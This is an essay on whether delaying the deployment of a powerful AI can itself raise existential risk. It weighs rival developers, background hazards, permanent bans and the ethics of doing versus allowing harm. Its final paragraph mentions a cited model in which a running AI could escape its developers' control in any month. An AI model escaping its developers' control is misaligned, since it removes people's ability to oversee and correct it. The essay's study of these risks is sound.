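# Can Delaying the Deployment of a Powerful AI Cause an Existential Catastrophe?

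## What does it mean to say that delay could cause a catastrophe?

A company that has built a powerful AI system can often make it less dangerous by delaying its deployment to test it and fix its faults. People who work on the ethics and strategy of AI disagree about whether the delay can itself lead to an existential catastrophe. Those who think it can argue that another developer may launch a less safe system in the meantime, that a war or an epidemic may come before the AI can help prevent it, or that the delay may never end.

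Suppose a company has a finished AI system. Its staff think that launching it today carries a 20% chance of catastrophe, and they expect another year of work to halve that chance. They also believe that a less careful rival is some months behind them. (These figures are invented, and nobody can measure such chances to the percentage point.) With no rival and no other dangers during the year, waiting would cut the risk by ten percentage points, and the case for it would be very strong. But the company gets its 10% launch only if the rival also holds off for the year. If the rival instead launches after six months, with a system that carries a 40% chance of catastrophe, the company will have replaced a 20% risk with a 40% risk by waiting.

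This kind of reasoning already shapes company policy. The AI developer Anthropic argues in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which governs the safeguards on its models, that the world could become less safe if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, though it adds that this situation has not yet arisen. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, earlier versions of the policy committed the company to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards, and this changed on 24 February 2026. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) estimates that any lead the front-runner now has is a few months, which would leave a company little time to work out whether pausing is safer once it faces that decision.

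### The terms

An existential catastrophe is human extinction or another permanent and drastic loss of humanity's long-term potential. Humanity can survive indefinitely and still fail to realise its potential, according to *existential catastrophe*, an entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023), the philosopher Hilary Greaves gives as examples a nuclear war after which a small population lives at subsistence level and advanced civilisation never returns, and a worldwide dictatorship that technology makes permanent.

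Deployment, or launch, means putting a finished AI system to work at a scale where nobody can easily undo its effects. Development is the work before that, such as designing and training the system. Delay is the time a developer deliberately waits before launching a system that is ready. A company that trains its models more slowly is not delaying in this sense. Bostrom also distinguishes the years before a system is technically ready from a deliberate pause afterwards. He concedes that there may be no single moment of launch, only a series of releases that reach further into the economy, but he expects the main considerations to still apply.

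Transition risk, which Bostrom calls step risk, is the one-off chance that launching the system causes an existential catastrophe. A pedestrian who crosses a busy road takes this kind of risk, because waiting another minute on the kerb does not make the crossing more dangerous. State risk accumulates for as long as the world stays in a vulnerable condition. A family in a house with bad wiring faces only a tiny chance of fire on any one night, but a much larger chance over many years. The background hazard is the yearly rate of state risk from causes other than the launch under discussion. If it were 0.1% a year, the total risk would be about 1% over a decade and 9.5% over a century.

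According to EA Forum's *State vs. step risk*, state risk always gives some reason to end the vulnerable condition soon, while step risk creates no presumption for or against postponing. A year's delay would reduce the company's 20% risk if the staff used the time to improve the system, but not if they idled. The same entry infers that most existential risk lies in transitions, because natural dangers tend to be state risks and the larger, man-made dangers tend to be step risks. If that were right, waiting would usually add little risk. The inference is loose, however, because man-made dangers can also be state risks. The danger from nuclear arsenals, for example, grows with every year that they stand ready.

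Bostrom compares the choice to that of a heart patient considering surgery. The operation may kill him, but without it he faces a small daily risk that accumulates until it kills him anyway. He may do well to wait for a better surgeon, but he bears that daily risk while he waits. The comparison shows that delaying a risky launch is also dangerous, but it fits the present question less well in two respects. The disease largely represents ordinary mortality, the 170,000 people who die every day, and those deaths do not amount to an existential catastrophe. The patient also has no reason to fear that a clumsier surgeon will operate on him by force if he waits, whereas delaying one AI may allow a less careful developer to launch another.

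### Three routes from delay to catastrophe

Bostrom lists fourteen ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. Many concern the politics of a government ban. For example, warnings could lose credibility when no disaster follows, or the system of control needed to enforce the ban could later become oppressive. Waiting itself could cause an existential catastrophe in three ways.

During the delay, a rival company or state that could launch a comparable system may launch something worse. Bostrom notes that a pause may shift the work to less scrupulous developers or less cooperative states. How much this matters depends on the strength of the first-mover effect, in which the first powerful AI launched largely settles what later ones can do. Where the effect is strong, a developer's loss of a few months' lead over its nearest rival could decide which developer's mistakes the world has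 to live with.

Even without a rival, other dangers may strike while a protective AI sits unused. Bostrom expects that a superintelligence with the right aims could help states avoid war and counter new biological weapons. A pause would prolong exposure to such dangers, including those from weaker AI systems already in use. But the danger must be existential, and the AI must be able to provide real help against it in time. For a short delay to be riskier than launching now, the background hazard must also be high. In the company's case, with the rival left out, launching today carries a 20% risk, while launching in a year carries a 10% risk plus the risk of a catastrophe in the meantime. Launching today would be less risky only if the background hazard for that year exceeded 11%, which is more than a hundred times the 0.1% assumed above.

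Finally, the delay may become permanent. Bostrom describes a moratorium that starts as a brief measure and becomes a lasting ban, or that governments keep extending without ever declaring it permanent. If humanity's long-term potential depends on advanced AI, never launching it would forfeit much of that potential. Someone who thinks that people could flourish for millions of years without such systems would reject that premise and see no existential catastrophe.

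An advocate of launching cannot simply add the danger of a reckless competitor to the danger of an eternal ban, because the two mostly arise in different situations. Bostrom thinks that competition among several developers would probably prevent endless postponement, and he worries about it mainly where a single developer dominates or an international body controls the timing.

The word "cause" also raises the question of whether the delay would itself be the catastrophe or only lead to one. Greaves discusses a person who helps somebody across the road and thereby, through an unpredictable chain of events, brings about a permanent dictatorship a century later. It seems strange to call the help a catastrophe. Examples like this lead her towards defining an existential catastrophe as an event that brings about the loss of a large fraction of the expected value of humanity's future, where expected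 value is the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. She thinks 90% would do as "a large fraction", and that 50% would also be reasonable.

The company's delay would not itself be an existential catastrophe on Greaves's definition, because the loss in expected value is too small. If a future without catastrophe has a value of 1 and a future with one has a value of 0, launching today has an expected value of 0.8. Waiting has an expected value of 0.6, assuming that the rival is certain to launch a system with a 40% risk of catastrophe and that only the first launch affects the outcome. The delay therefore loses a quarter of the expected value of launching today. That is still an enormous loss. The delay raises the risk of an existential catastrophe, and if the rival's system then causes one, the delay will have been one of the causes, and a foreseeable one.

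A delay that never ends raises a different difficulty, because it may not be an event at all. Greaves remarks that one may naturally regard never settling space as a non-event, and therefore not as a catastrophe, whereas an event that made settlement far less likely could still be one. By the same reasoning, never launching a powerful AI would not in itself be an existential catastrophe, but adopting an irreversible worldwide ban might be.

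### The rival argument in premises

Anthropic invokes the route through a rival, which is the most urgent route when leads are short. The full argument for launching has four premises.

1. Rivals will proceed. If the company waits, at least one of them will launch a comparable system before the wait is over. Would they do so even if the company offered to wait together with them?
2. The rival's system would be more dangerous than the company's own. How good are developers at judging that a rival is worse, given that each of them has a motive to think so?
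3. The company's own launch would stop the rival's system or contain the harm from it. When does going first have that effect, so that one developer's caution really hands the decisive launch to someone worse?
4. The company's own launch is safe enough, which means that launching now carries less existential risk than any form of waiting open to the company. How long should a developer wait, and is there a safe window, a period after launching has become less risky than waiting and before a less careful rival launches?

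If all four hold, launching now carries the least existential risk. If any one is false, this argument fails, though another argument for launching might succeed.

The case for launching first depends on the claim that the company's launch would stop or contain the rival's. Suppose that it would do neither. The company launches with a 20% risk of catastrophe, the rival still launches half a year later with a 40% risk, and the two risks are independent. The probability that the world survives both launches is 0.8 × 0.6, or 48%, so the total risk is 52%. If the company had never launched, the world would have faced only the rival's 40% risk. A dangerous rival is therefore a reason to launch only if the launch reduces the danger from that rival, for example by helping defenders close the security holes that a hostile system would exploit.

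Whether a launch is "safe enough" also depends on more than one alternative, since the company could wait for less than a full year. If its risk falls at a steady proportional rate and halves in a year, the risk is about 17% after three months. With a rival six months behind, the company could wait those three months, lower the risk by three points, and still be ahead. Bostrom finds it relatively attractive for the front-runner to pause in this way and use some of its lead for precautions, partly because the pause ends by itself when a competitor catches up. If the company can wait briefly and doing so lowers the risk, the fourth premise is false of a launch today, and the argument for launching now fails. The first three premises may still hold, in which case they give the company a reason to launch before its rival, but not to launch at once.

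### Costs, risks and the decision to launch

People who discuss delay often fail to separate three claims that need quite different support: that delay has downsides, that it can raise existential risk, and that a developer should therefore launch.

About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, so if a powerful AI could save even a small share of them, a year's delay would mean a great many preventable deaths. How much weight these deaths carry depends on whose interests count. A person-affecting view counts only the interests of people who already exist, so their deaths are the central concern. An impersonal view also counts all possible future people, so existential risk dominates and a year's delay matters mainly through its effect on that risk. Bostrom adopts the person-affecting view in his paper and leaves the impersonal one for later work. His conclusion that even a high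 probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting is therefore about the lives of people now alive, and does not imply that delay makes an existential catastrophe more likely.

The claim that delay can raise existential risk is about probabilities, and it will be true in some circumstances and false in others. Anthropic makes this kind of claim when it writes that a pause by one developer "could result in a world that is less safe". To establish it for a particular case, one has to identify how the delay would raise the risk, then compare the risk it adds with the risk that the extra safety work removes.

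Even if delaying is riskier than launching, it does not follow that the developer should launch. The company may have a better option, such as a shorter wait or an agreement with the rival. Its estimate of 20% may be badly wrong. Causing a disaster may be worse than failing to prevent one, and it is far from obvious that a private company is entitled to impose a one-in-five chance of catastrophe on everybody else, even to spare them a larger chance. Bostrom writes that his analysis does not on its own support any particular policy. He tentatively suggests moving quickly until a capable system exists, then being ready to slow down before full deployment, when a brief pause could do the most good.

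## Is refusing to launch morally the same as causing the harm that follows?

Suppose the company waits, the rival launches its less safe system six months later, and that system causes an existential catastrophe. The company foresaw the danger and could have launched first. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether letting harm happen is as bad as doing it, and the company's responsibility depends on the answer. If the two are equally bad, the company is as responsible as if its own system had caused the catastrophe.

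### Waiting as one option among others

Expected-value decision theory compares waiting with launching on equal terms. The company's choice between a 20% risk and a 40% risk assumed that the rival was certain to launch. Suppose instead that the rival launches with probability p and that, if it does not, the company launches at the end of the year with a 10% risk. Waiting then carries a total risk of 0.4p + 0.1(1 − p), compared with 20% for launching today. If these are the only options, waiting is better when p is below one third, and launching today is better when p is above it.

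This calculation doesn't depend on which option the company calls doing nothing. Launching adds a 20% risk compared with a world in which nobody launches, and removes 20 percentage points of risk compared with one in which the rival launches first. But changing the baseline shifts every option's score by the same amount, so their order stays the same.

The calculation identifies the option with the best expected outcome, but concluding that the company ought to choose that option requires a moral premise. Smart and Williams (1973), in *Utilitarianism for and against*, take opposite sides on that premise. J. J. C. Smart defends act-utilitarianism, the view that an act's rightness depends only on how good its total consequences are. One might try to accommodate other moral views by counting "a catastrophe that we caused" as a worse outcome than "a catastrophe that they caused". Smart warns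 against stretching the idea of a consequence this far, because every moral theory would then count as utilitarian. Decision theory allows outcomes to be described this way, however, so whether it matters who does the harm is a question for ethics.

### Doing harm and allowing it

Critics of Smart's view usually hold that doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* describes Philippa Foot's influential account, on which people do harm if they start the sequence of events that leads to it, or keep that sequence going when it would otherwise have stopped. They allow harm if they remove an obstacle to the sequence or fail to stop it. On this account, a company whose AI causes a catastrophe has started the harmful sequence, while a company that waited has only failed to stop the sequence its rival started.

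The distinction between causing harm and allowing it does not depend on whether anyone physically acts. Foot observes that an actor who fails to turn up spoils the performance, rather than allowing it to be spoiled. Similarly, if the company has set its system to go live automatically on Friday and the staff let it, they launch it by doing nothing.

James Rachels tried to show that the distinction between causing harm and allowing it has no moral weight. In his example, Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath. Jones plans to do the same, but finds the boy already unconscious under the water and leaves him there. Jones seems no better than Smith. Warren Quinn replies that the distinction concerns how much it takes to justify an act, not how much blame an unjustified act deserves. Smith and Jones have no justification, so they can be equally bad. The company has serious reasons both to launch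 and to wait, so a difference in the standard of justification would matter in its case.

Quinn bases the distinction on rights. He argues that if others could injure a man whenever they stood to gain more than he stood to lose, his body would not really be his own, so rights against interference must be stronger than rights to be helped. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also reports Frances Howard-Snyder's objection that this reasoning would work as well for any arbitrary division of rights, such as one between the upper and lower halves of the body. Fiona Woollard tries to justify this particular division. She argues that doing harm intrudes on what belongs to the victim and a duty to prevent harm intrudes on what belongs to the agent, so people need both protection from harm and some freedom not to help. That freedom seems much less important for a company with an AI on its servers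 than for a person whose body is at stake. But protection from harm matters a great deal here, because an unsafe launch threatens everybody.

How much weight the distinction between causing and allowing harm should carry is unclear. Frances Kamm imagines a runaway trolley heading for five people, and a bystander who could turn it towards five others. He should not turn it, even though five people die either way. By analogy, a company whose system is exactly as dangerous as its rival's should not launch it. If the company's system carries a 39% risk and the rival's 40%, Smart's view favours launching, while a defender of the distinction may require a larger gap. Someone who counted an imposed risk as twice as bad as an allowed one would be undecided between launching a system with a 20% risk and allowing a rival to launch one with a 40% risk. There is no agreed way to set such a multiplier,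 and some defenders of the distinction would refuse to use one.

### When is an omission a cause?

An advocate of launching may say that the company would have caused the catastrophe anyway, by omission. Most modern accounts of causation allow omissions to be causes. On the counterfactual account, roughly, one event causes another if the second would not have happened without the first. If a house-sitter forgets to water the plants and they die, her failure caused their death, because they would have lived had she watered them. The company's delay would likewise count as a cause of the catastrophe, provided that launching would have stopped the rival.

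Far too many omissions pass this test. The plants would also have lived if the postman had watered them, or the King of England. In *Causation by Omission* (2005), the philosopher Sarah McGrath suggests that an omission is a cause only if the missing act was a normal one, where "normal" covers what somebody was supposed to do. This would exclude the postman and the King, since only the house-sitter was supposed to water the plants.

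The rival would not have caused a catastrophe if its government had banned the launch, its chip supplier had refused to sell, or its engineers had resigned. In a broad sense, these omissions all caused the catastrophe, and so did the company's delay. We can single out the delay on McGrath's account only if we assume that the company was supposed to launch, which is what the argument was meant to prove.

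### George the chemist

Bernard Williams, Smart's opponent in the book, invented a case that closely resembles the company's. George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and cannot find a job. His health is poor, his wife has to work to support them, and the strain is harming their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid job at a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George says he opposes such weapons. The older chemist replies that the research will continue anyway, and that if George refuses, the job will go to a man without scruples who will probably push the research along faster. He admits that he is making the offer partly because this other man alarms him.

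A utilitarian will say that George should obviously take the job. Williams traces this answer to what he calls negative responsibility, the doctrine that people are as responsible for what they allow or fail to prevent as for what they bring about themselves. He thinks this doctrine follows from consequentialism, the view that value ultimately lies in states of affairs. If only states of affairs matter, it makes no difference whether George or someone else brings about an outcome.

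Williams objects that other people's projects then dictate what George must do. George may have built his life around opposing such weapons, and utilitarianism requires him to set that opposition aside because of who happens to be next in line for the job. Williams calls this an attack on George's integrity, because it separates his actions from the convictions they should come from.

The consequentialist can reply that George is protecting his conscience while other people are harmed. Williams considers this charge of "self-indulgent squeamishness" and argues that it is circular, because it treats George's unease as merely an unpleasant feeling when the unease expresses his judgement that the work is wrong. This defends George's sincerity, but it would not help the people whom the weapons kill.

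In a second case from Williams, Jim, a botanist in South America, comes upon soldiers about to shoot twenty captives. As a guest's privilege, their captain offers to free the others if Jim shoots one captive himself. If Jim declines, a soldier called Pedro will shoot all twenty. Williams thinks the utilitarian is wrong about George but probably right that Jim should shoot. He also remarks that the captives rightly have no interest in Jim's integrity.

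A developer that fears a reckless rival faces the same argument as George. In both cases the argument favours the option that makes money, which is a reason to examine it carefully. But integrity is a weaker defence for a company than for George. Individual engineers may have built their lives around a conviction, and may refuse to take part in a launch they think is wrong, but a company has no life of that kind. The consequentialist seems to be right on this point, since the people endangered by the rival's system care no more about whether the company avoided doing wrong itself than the captives care about whether Jim did.

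Other differences make launching harder to defend than taking the job. George keeps the zealous man out by filling the only post, whereas a launch may not keep the rival out. George could also do little harm by working slowly, while a launch may itself kill everyone. This makes the company more like Jim, who has to do something terrible himself to prevent something worse. Unlike Jim, however, the company has only estimates of what will happen if it refuses, and it has not asked the people it would put at risk, whereas the captives are begging Jim to accept.

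The public's consent matters even if the launch is in its interest. If the company's figures are right, launching cuts each person's risk from 40% to 20%, and most people would presumably prefer that. A surgeon may presume an unconscious patient's consent because she cannot ask him. But the company could consult the public by showing its evidence to governments and asking them to decide. If the rival is only days away, there may be no time for this, but the company would then have to explain why it had not asked earlier.

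Williams also considers the precedent that an act may set, but dismisses this concern in George's case because George is not a public figure. A leading AI developer, however, can set a precedent. If it launches an unsafe system because a rival might otherwise do so, other developers can cite its example to justify the same choice. A consequentialist should count that against launching.

### The rival's own decision

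The rival also has to decide to launch, and could decline. Lawyers would ask whether this decision is an intervening act, because a free and deliberate act by someone else can break the chain of causation between a defendant's conduct and the harm. Williams makes a similar point about Pedro. If Jim refuses, the killings are an outcome of his refusal, but he does not make them happen. Jim's refusal only leaves Pedro an opportunity to carry out intentions of his own. Williams adds that the captain would be lying if he told Jim, "you leave me with no alternative".

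Pedro is no less a killer because Jim foresaw what he would do, but Jim's foresight does give him something to answer for. A landlord who leaves the front door unlocked when he knows a burglar is working the street does not become a burglar, but his tenants can fairly blame him, because it was his job to lock the door. Blaming him does not make the burglar less guilty, since responsibility is not a fixed quantity to be divided between them. Similarly, the rival would be fully responsible for a reckless launch, and the company might still have to explain why it did not prevent it.

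How much the company has to explain depends partly on how sure it was that harm would follow. Williams describes negative responsibility in terms of a person who knows what will follow if he refrains, and he leaves open how hard a person must try to find out. A company that only suspects a competitor of carelessness does not have that knowledge.

The captain's excuse is no better when the company uses it. If the company launches, it cannot truthfully say that its rival left it no alternative, because it could have waited, however bad that would have been. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites an example from Howard-Snyder in which Franz, an SS officer, tortures a prisoner to death. If Franz had stayed at home with a sore throat, his colleague Hans would have done the same thing at the same time. Howard-Snyder says that this does not lessen Franz's wrongdoing at all. The comparison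 is fair to a developer whose system is no safer than the rival's and whose only defence is that somebody else would have launched anyway, but not to one that launches to reduce the danger, since Franz did nothing for his victim by taking Hans's place.

### Is the preference for waiting a bias?

Some of the intuition in favour of waiting may be a preference for leaving things as they are. Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, define status quo bias as an irrational preference for an option because it preserves the status quo. In a survey they cite, Californian electricity customers chose between six combinations of price and reliability. Of those who already had a reliable supply, 60.2% chose to keep it, and only 5.7% chose the cheaper, less reliable service that a second group had. Of that second group, 58.3% chose to keep theirs, and only 5.8% chose the reliable one.

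The reversal test applies to anything that can be increased or decreased. If someone thinks that increasing it would make things worse and that reducing it would not make things better, they need to explain why the present level is better than the levels on either side, which is unlikely to be true by chance. If they cannot, there is reason to suspect bias. A company that plans a twelve-month delay, and rejects both six months and eighteen, should be able to say why. It may have a good reason, such as its safety team expecting most of the improvement to come in the first year.

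The test is less effective against someone who opposes the launch altogether. Bostrom and Ord accept that leaving things alone can be prudent when a change has very high potential losses and quite low potential gains. They also concede that the test tends to be less conclusive for very large changes, and launching a powerful AI would be one. They leave open whether there are moral constraints that don't depend on consequences, so the test does not show that the distinction between doing and allowing is a bias. Clarke (2016), in *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement*, argues that the test is useful in fewer circumstances than Bostrom and Ord recognise.

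Bostrom and Ord have a stronger version, the Double Reversal Test. They imagine that a poison in the water supply makes everyone less intelligent, and that a permanent gene therapy exactly offsets the loss. When the poison later disappears, nobody would want to undo the therapy's benefit. They infer that the case for the therapy would be strong even if there had never been a poison.

This inference fails for a launch with a large transition risk. If a plague had a 50% chance of destroying humanity, it would be worth launching an AI that would certainly stop the plague but carried a 20% transition risk. Once the plague had gone and the AI had proved safe, switching it off would be foolish. But that does not mean anyone should have launched it without the plague, because the plague made the 20% risk worth taking.

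### Precaution on both sides

Opponents of launching may appeal to the precautionary principle instead. Its strong form forbids any activity that might cause serious harm until someone has shown that it is safe. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that such a principle forbids both action and inaction, because both carry risks. One of his examples is the approval of new medicines, where long trials protect patients from dangerous drugs, but other patients may die waiting for a good one. The strong principle would likewise forbid the company from launching, because of the 20% risk, and from waiting, because of the 40% risk.

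A defender could avoid the contradiction by applying the principle only to harms the company would do itself. The principle would then forbid launching and permit waiting, but it would rely on the distinction between doing and allowing, which has several difficulties. One, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to Andreas Mogensen and William MacAskill, is that anything people do may lead to unforeseeable harm in the distant future. Someone who gave priority to not doing harm would then have to do as little as possible. To avoid this, the principle would have to cover only foreseeable harms, and the 20% risk is clearly foreseeable.

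A better reply treats precaution as a demand for evidence. A company that proposes to put everyone at risk should have to show how dangerous its own system is, how dangerous the rival's is, and why launching would help, and it should let outsiders check its reasoning. Sunstein does not object to weaker forms of precaution, and this one does not forbid every option. But this form favours waiting whenever little is known about the rival's system, which can be a mistake, because a system is no safer when outsiders cannot inspect it. Bostrom and Ord similarly argue that uncertainty alone is no reason to keep things as they are, because a change may also turn out better than expected.

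### What a developer has to answer for

A developer may be more responsible for the harm if it helped create the danger, for example by publishing the methods that the rival used. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a woman who has poisoned a teapot and still has time to warn the man who will drink from it. If she has to choose between warning him and saving five strangers from drowning, it seems she must warn him, because otherwise she will have killed him. But if five people are about to drink the tea and an unconscious man is lying across the only road to them, it seems she must not drive over him to warn them.

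By the same reasoning, a company that helped arm its rival has a stronger duty than a bystander to prevent the harm, but that duty does not permit every means of doing so. The comparison is not exact, because the man in the road is not one of the people she is trying to save. A launch that actually reduced the danger to everyone would be easier to defend than driving over him.

The philosopher Jonathan Bennett thought it a muddle to treat "I could have prevented it, but I did not" as much like "I had nothing to do with it". A company that deliberately holds back a system that could have averted a catastrophe can say only the first. Because it chose to wait, it owes other people an explanation of why it thought waiting was safer, what it knew about its rival and how it used the time. If the rival then launches and the catastrophe follows, the company may be guilty of failing to prevent it.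 That could be a very grave failure, but it is not morally the same as launching the rival's system.

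## Could delay be an existential catastrophe if there were no rivals?

The company's year of waiting looked dangerous mainly because a rival could launch during it. Without a rival, waiting could still do harm in three ways that differ enormously in scale: it would postpone whatever good the AI could do, the delay might become permanent, and some other disaster might strike before it ended.

### The price of being late

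In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimates how many lives humanity forgoes by settling space later than it could. He counts about 10¹³ stars in the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own. Advanced computers around each star might perform 10⁴² operations a second, and simulating a human brain takes about 10¹⁷, so each star could support 10²⁵ minds and the whole supercluster 10³⁸ at any one time. If a life lasts about a century, humanity forgoes 10³⁸ lives for each century of delay, or roughly 10²⁹ for every second. For readers who doubt that a computer could house a person, he also gives a lower estimate of more than ten trillion lives a second, based on ten billion biological humans per star.

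Bostrom concludes that a utilitarian should put safety first, even though these numbers seem to favor hurrying, because galaxies last for billions of years and nobody can change the date of settlement by more than years or decades. If the future lasts a billion years and produces value at a steady rate, arriving a year late loses a billionth of that value. An extra percentage point of existential risk loses a hundredth of it on average, as much as ten million years of delay. Bostrom says "over 10 million years" because galaxies last for more than a billion.

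The company could cut the risk of launching from 20% to 10% with a year of safety work. On the same assumptions, it would still break even if that work took 111 million years, provided that nothing else went wrong in the meantime (0.9 × 889 million years is about 0.8 × 1 billion years). A steady rate is a simplification, because a civilisation spreading through space would start small, but this hardly helps the case for speed. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom says that such a civilisation would need billions of years to reach even 1% of the resources it could eventually have, and calls a delay of several million years "brief".

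The result depends on giving distant lives full weight. Someone who discounted future value by 1% a year would treat a billion-year future as worth about a hundred years of value at today's rate, and would accept little more than a year of delay to reduce the risk by one percentage point. Even then, a year's delay would lose about 1% of the future's value, far short of Greaves's threshold of 50% or 90% for an existential catastrophe.

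Bostrom's title "Astronomical Waste" refers to the cost of expanding into space late, but the EA Forum's entry *astronomical waste* notes that writers often use the phrase for the cost of never expanding, such as when an asteroid wipes out humanity. Anyone who quotes his figure of 10²⁹ lives lost per second of delay as a reason to launch quickly leaves out his conclusion that utilitarians should put reducing existential risk ahead of speed.

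People alive now have more reason to object to a delay, because someone who dies a year before a cure for ageing gets no benefit from it. Bostrom argued in 2003 that a person-affecting utilitarian should therefore care about speed as well as safety, and should weigh people's risk of dying of old age against their risk of dying in a catastrophe. He thought this followed even if there was only about a 1% chance that anyone now living would survive to enjoy the benefits. But deaths during a delay, though tragic, would not make the delay an existential catastrophe.

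### When a delay never ends

Delay does little harm only if the good future eventually arrives. In a 2013 paper, Bostrom divides existential catastrophes into four classes using the idea of technological maturity, a level of productivity and control over nature close to the highest feasible.

- Human extinction: humanity dies out before it reaches technological maturity.
- Permanent stagnation: humanity survives but never reaches maturity. Civilisation may collapse for good, collapse and recover over and over again, or level off on a plateau.
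- Flawed realisation: humanity reaches maturity in a way that wastes most of the value it could have had, and nobody can put this right.
- Subsequent ruination: humanity reaches maturity with good prospects and later ruins them.

Never developing superintelligence could count as permanent stagnation, because humanity might level off far below what it could have achieved. This assumes no other way to reach maturity. If human scientists could reach it without superintelligence in ten thousand years, a permanent ban would only delay it. Bostrom includes superintelligent minds among the things a mature civilisation could build, but a civilisation that lacked only those might still come close to the highest feasible productivity.

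It also assumes that most of the value lies beyond the plateau. Bostrom calculates that a billion people living on Earth for a billion years would amount to 10¹⁶ lives. His lower bound for biological humans spread across the reachable universe is 10³⁴ years of life, or about 10³² lives of a century each. For someone who adds up the value of lives, the happiest possible future on Earth is therefore worth a tiny fraction of what humanity could have had. Even for someone content with that future, it would end in about a billion years, when the sun will make the planet uninhabitable.

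Bostrom says that a civilisation need not use its technologies to be mature, as long as it could develop and deploy them quickly if it chose to. If a company finished an AI that could supply those technologies and then locked it away for ever, humanity might already count as mature. Leaving the system unused would then be a flawed realisation rather than stagnation, but Bostrom's definition of a flawed realisation requires that nobody can put it right. As long as somebody can still launch the system, humanity has not lost its potential.

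Few people who call for a delay want it to be permanent. Bostrom notes in his 2026 paper that even Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who propose a worldwide ban of unlimited duration, seem to favour building superintelligence eventually. He worries that a delay could become permanent without anybody intending it. He compares the decision-makers to a swimmer who keeps putting off getting into cold water. People often discount the near future far more steeply than the distant future, so a launch that seems sensible when it is ten years away may seem frightening on the day. The decision-makers then postpone it, and do the same when the new date comes.

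This can happen even if nobody is inconsistent. Suppose the people who control the launch are always healthy and in their fifties. They can expect to live another thirty years, so it may suit them to wait twenty for a safer system. Twenty years later they have retired, and their successors make the same calculation. Each group has a sensible reason to wait, and the elderly and the sick, who would gain most from an early launch, never get to decide.

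Repeated postponement is right, however, as long as each extra year of safety work removes more risk than the year adds. It becomes a mistake when the work stops producing improvements and decision-makers keep waiting out of habit. If at each annual review they asked only whether the system was perfectly safe, they would not notice the difference, because the answer would always be no.

A ban may also become entrenched. Bostrom thinks a government moratorium is less likely to last too long if officials adopt it for technical reasons than if a political movement stigmatizes the idea of superintelligence. He also thinks a ban is more likely to become permanent if it is international and tightly enforced, because development could not continue elsewhere.

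It is hard to say how likely any of this is, and Bostrom gives no probability. A rough calculation suggests that a delay must be extraordinarily stable to last for ever. If there were a 1% chance each year that the people in charge would change their minds or lose control, the delay would have a 37% chance of lasting a century, but only about one chance in 23,000 of lasting a millennium. Bostrom argued similarly in 2013 that the longer the period one considers, the more likely humanity is to leave a plateau, either by advancing or by collapsing.

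A delay would be permanent only if something pushed the yearly chance of ending it almost to zero. Bostrom's example is a global regime that blocks new technology and uses constant surveillance and mind-altering drugs to make its own overthrow impossible. A company cannot make a delay permanent just by not deploying its own system. It may have no rival this year, but other people would have many opportunities to build another system over the following centuries. The risk of permanent delay is therefore an objection to certain kinds of worldwide ban, but only a weak objection to a company waiting a year or two.

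Even a temporary delay could end in catastrophe if it were very long. A thousand-year delay would itself lose only a millionth of the value of a billion-year future. But if other causes of catastrophe posed a combined risk of 0.1% a year, there would be a 63% chance of a catastrophe during that time.

### How dangerous is the wait itself?

Bostrom points out that the British government's Stern Review, a 2006 study of the economics of climate change, assumed a 0.1% yearly chance of human extinction when working out how much weight to give the future. The figure was an input to an economic calculation, and nobody had measured it.

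Estimates by people who study existential risk are of a similar size. Bostrom wrote in 2013 that they typically put the total risk for this century at 10–20%. He also cites an informal 2008 poll, mostly of academic experts, whose median answer was a 19% chance of extinction by 2100. Spread evenly over a century, 10–20% is 0.1–0.2% a year. These totals include the risk from AI, which must be subtracted to find the risk from other causes during a delay. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the total existential risk over the next hundred years at about one in six, and the risk from AI that does not share human aims at one in ten. Subtracting the AI risk leaves about 7%, or a little under 0.1% a year.

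So 0.1% is a reasonable round number, but the agreement between these sources isn't strong evidence for it. Bostrom says that such estimates rely heavily on subjective judgement and that the true figure could be much higher or lower. Natural disasters contribute very little to the risk, since humanity has survived them for hundreds of thousands of years. Most of the risk comes from technologies that are new or don't exist yet, so there is no similar track record for them.

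The following table gives the chance of catastrophe during delays of different lengths, with rates ten times lower and ten times higher for comparison.

| Background hazard | 1 year | 10 years | 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% a year | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% |
| 0.1% a year | 0.1% | 1% | 9.5% |
| 1% a year | 1% | 9.6% | 63% |

At 0.1%, a ten-year delay costs about one percentage point of risk. It would be worth it to the company if ten years of work lowered the risk of launching from 20% to anything below about 19.2%. That is not much to ask of a safety team. But if the risk of launching were already down to 1%, ten years of waiting would cost as much as the team could possibly gain, even if it made the system perfectly safe. A low background hazard therefore supports waiting while the system is dangerous, and gives much less support to waiting for perfection. (The exact point at which to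 stop depends on how fast the risk is falling, which a later section takes up.)

Both calculations favor launching by assuming that a successful launch removes the background hazard completely and at once. An AI that could prevent pandemics but not nuclear war would remove only part of that hazard. The less the AI could protect against other dangers, the less risk the company would add by delaying its launch.

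The hazard may also change during the delay. In his 2026 paper, Bostrom expects that if the world's death rate shifts sharply around the time superintelligence becomes possible, it will probably shift for the worse. For example, slightly weaker AI systems could help people make biological weapons, or raise the stakes between states enough to start a major war. If the yearly hazard rose to 1%, the company would lose one percentage point by waiting a year but would still gain ten from the safety work.

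AI that is already in use may also be hazardous. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan (2026) models an AI company that faces danger both from moving to a stronger model and from operating its current one, which could escape its developers' control in any month that it runs. Pausing development suspends the first danger but not the second.

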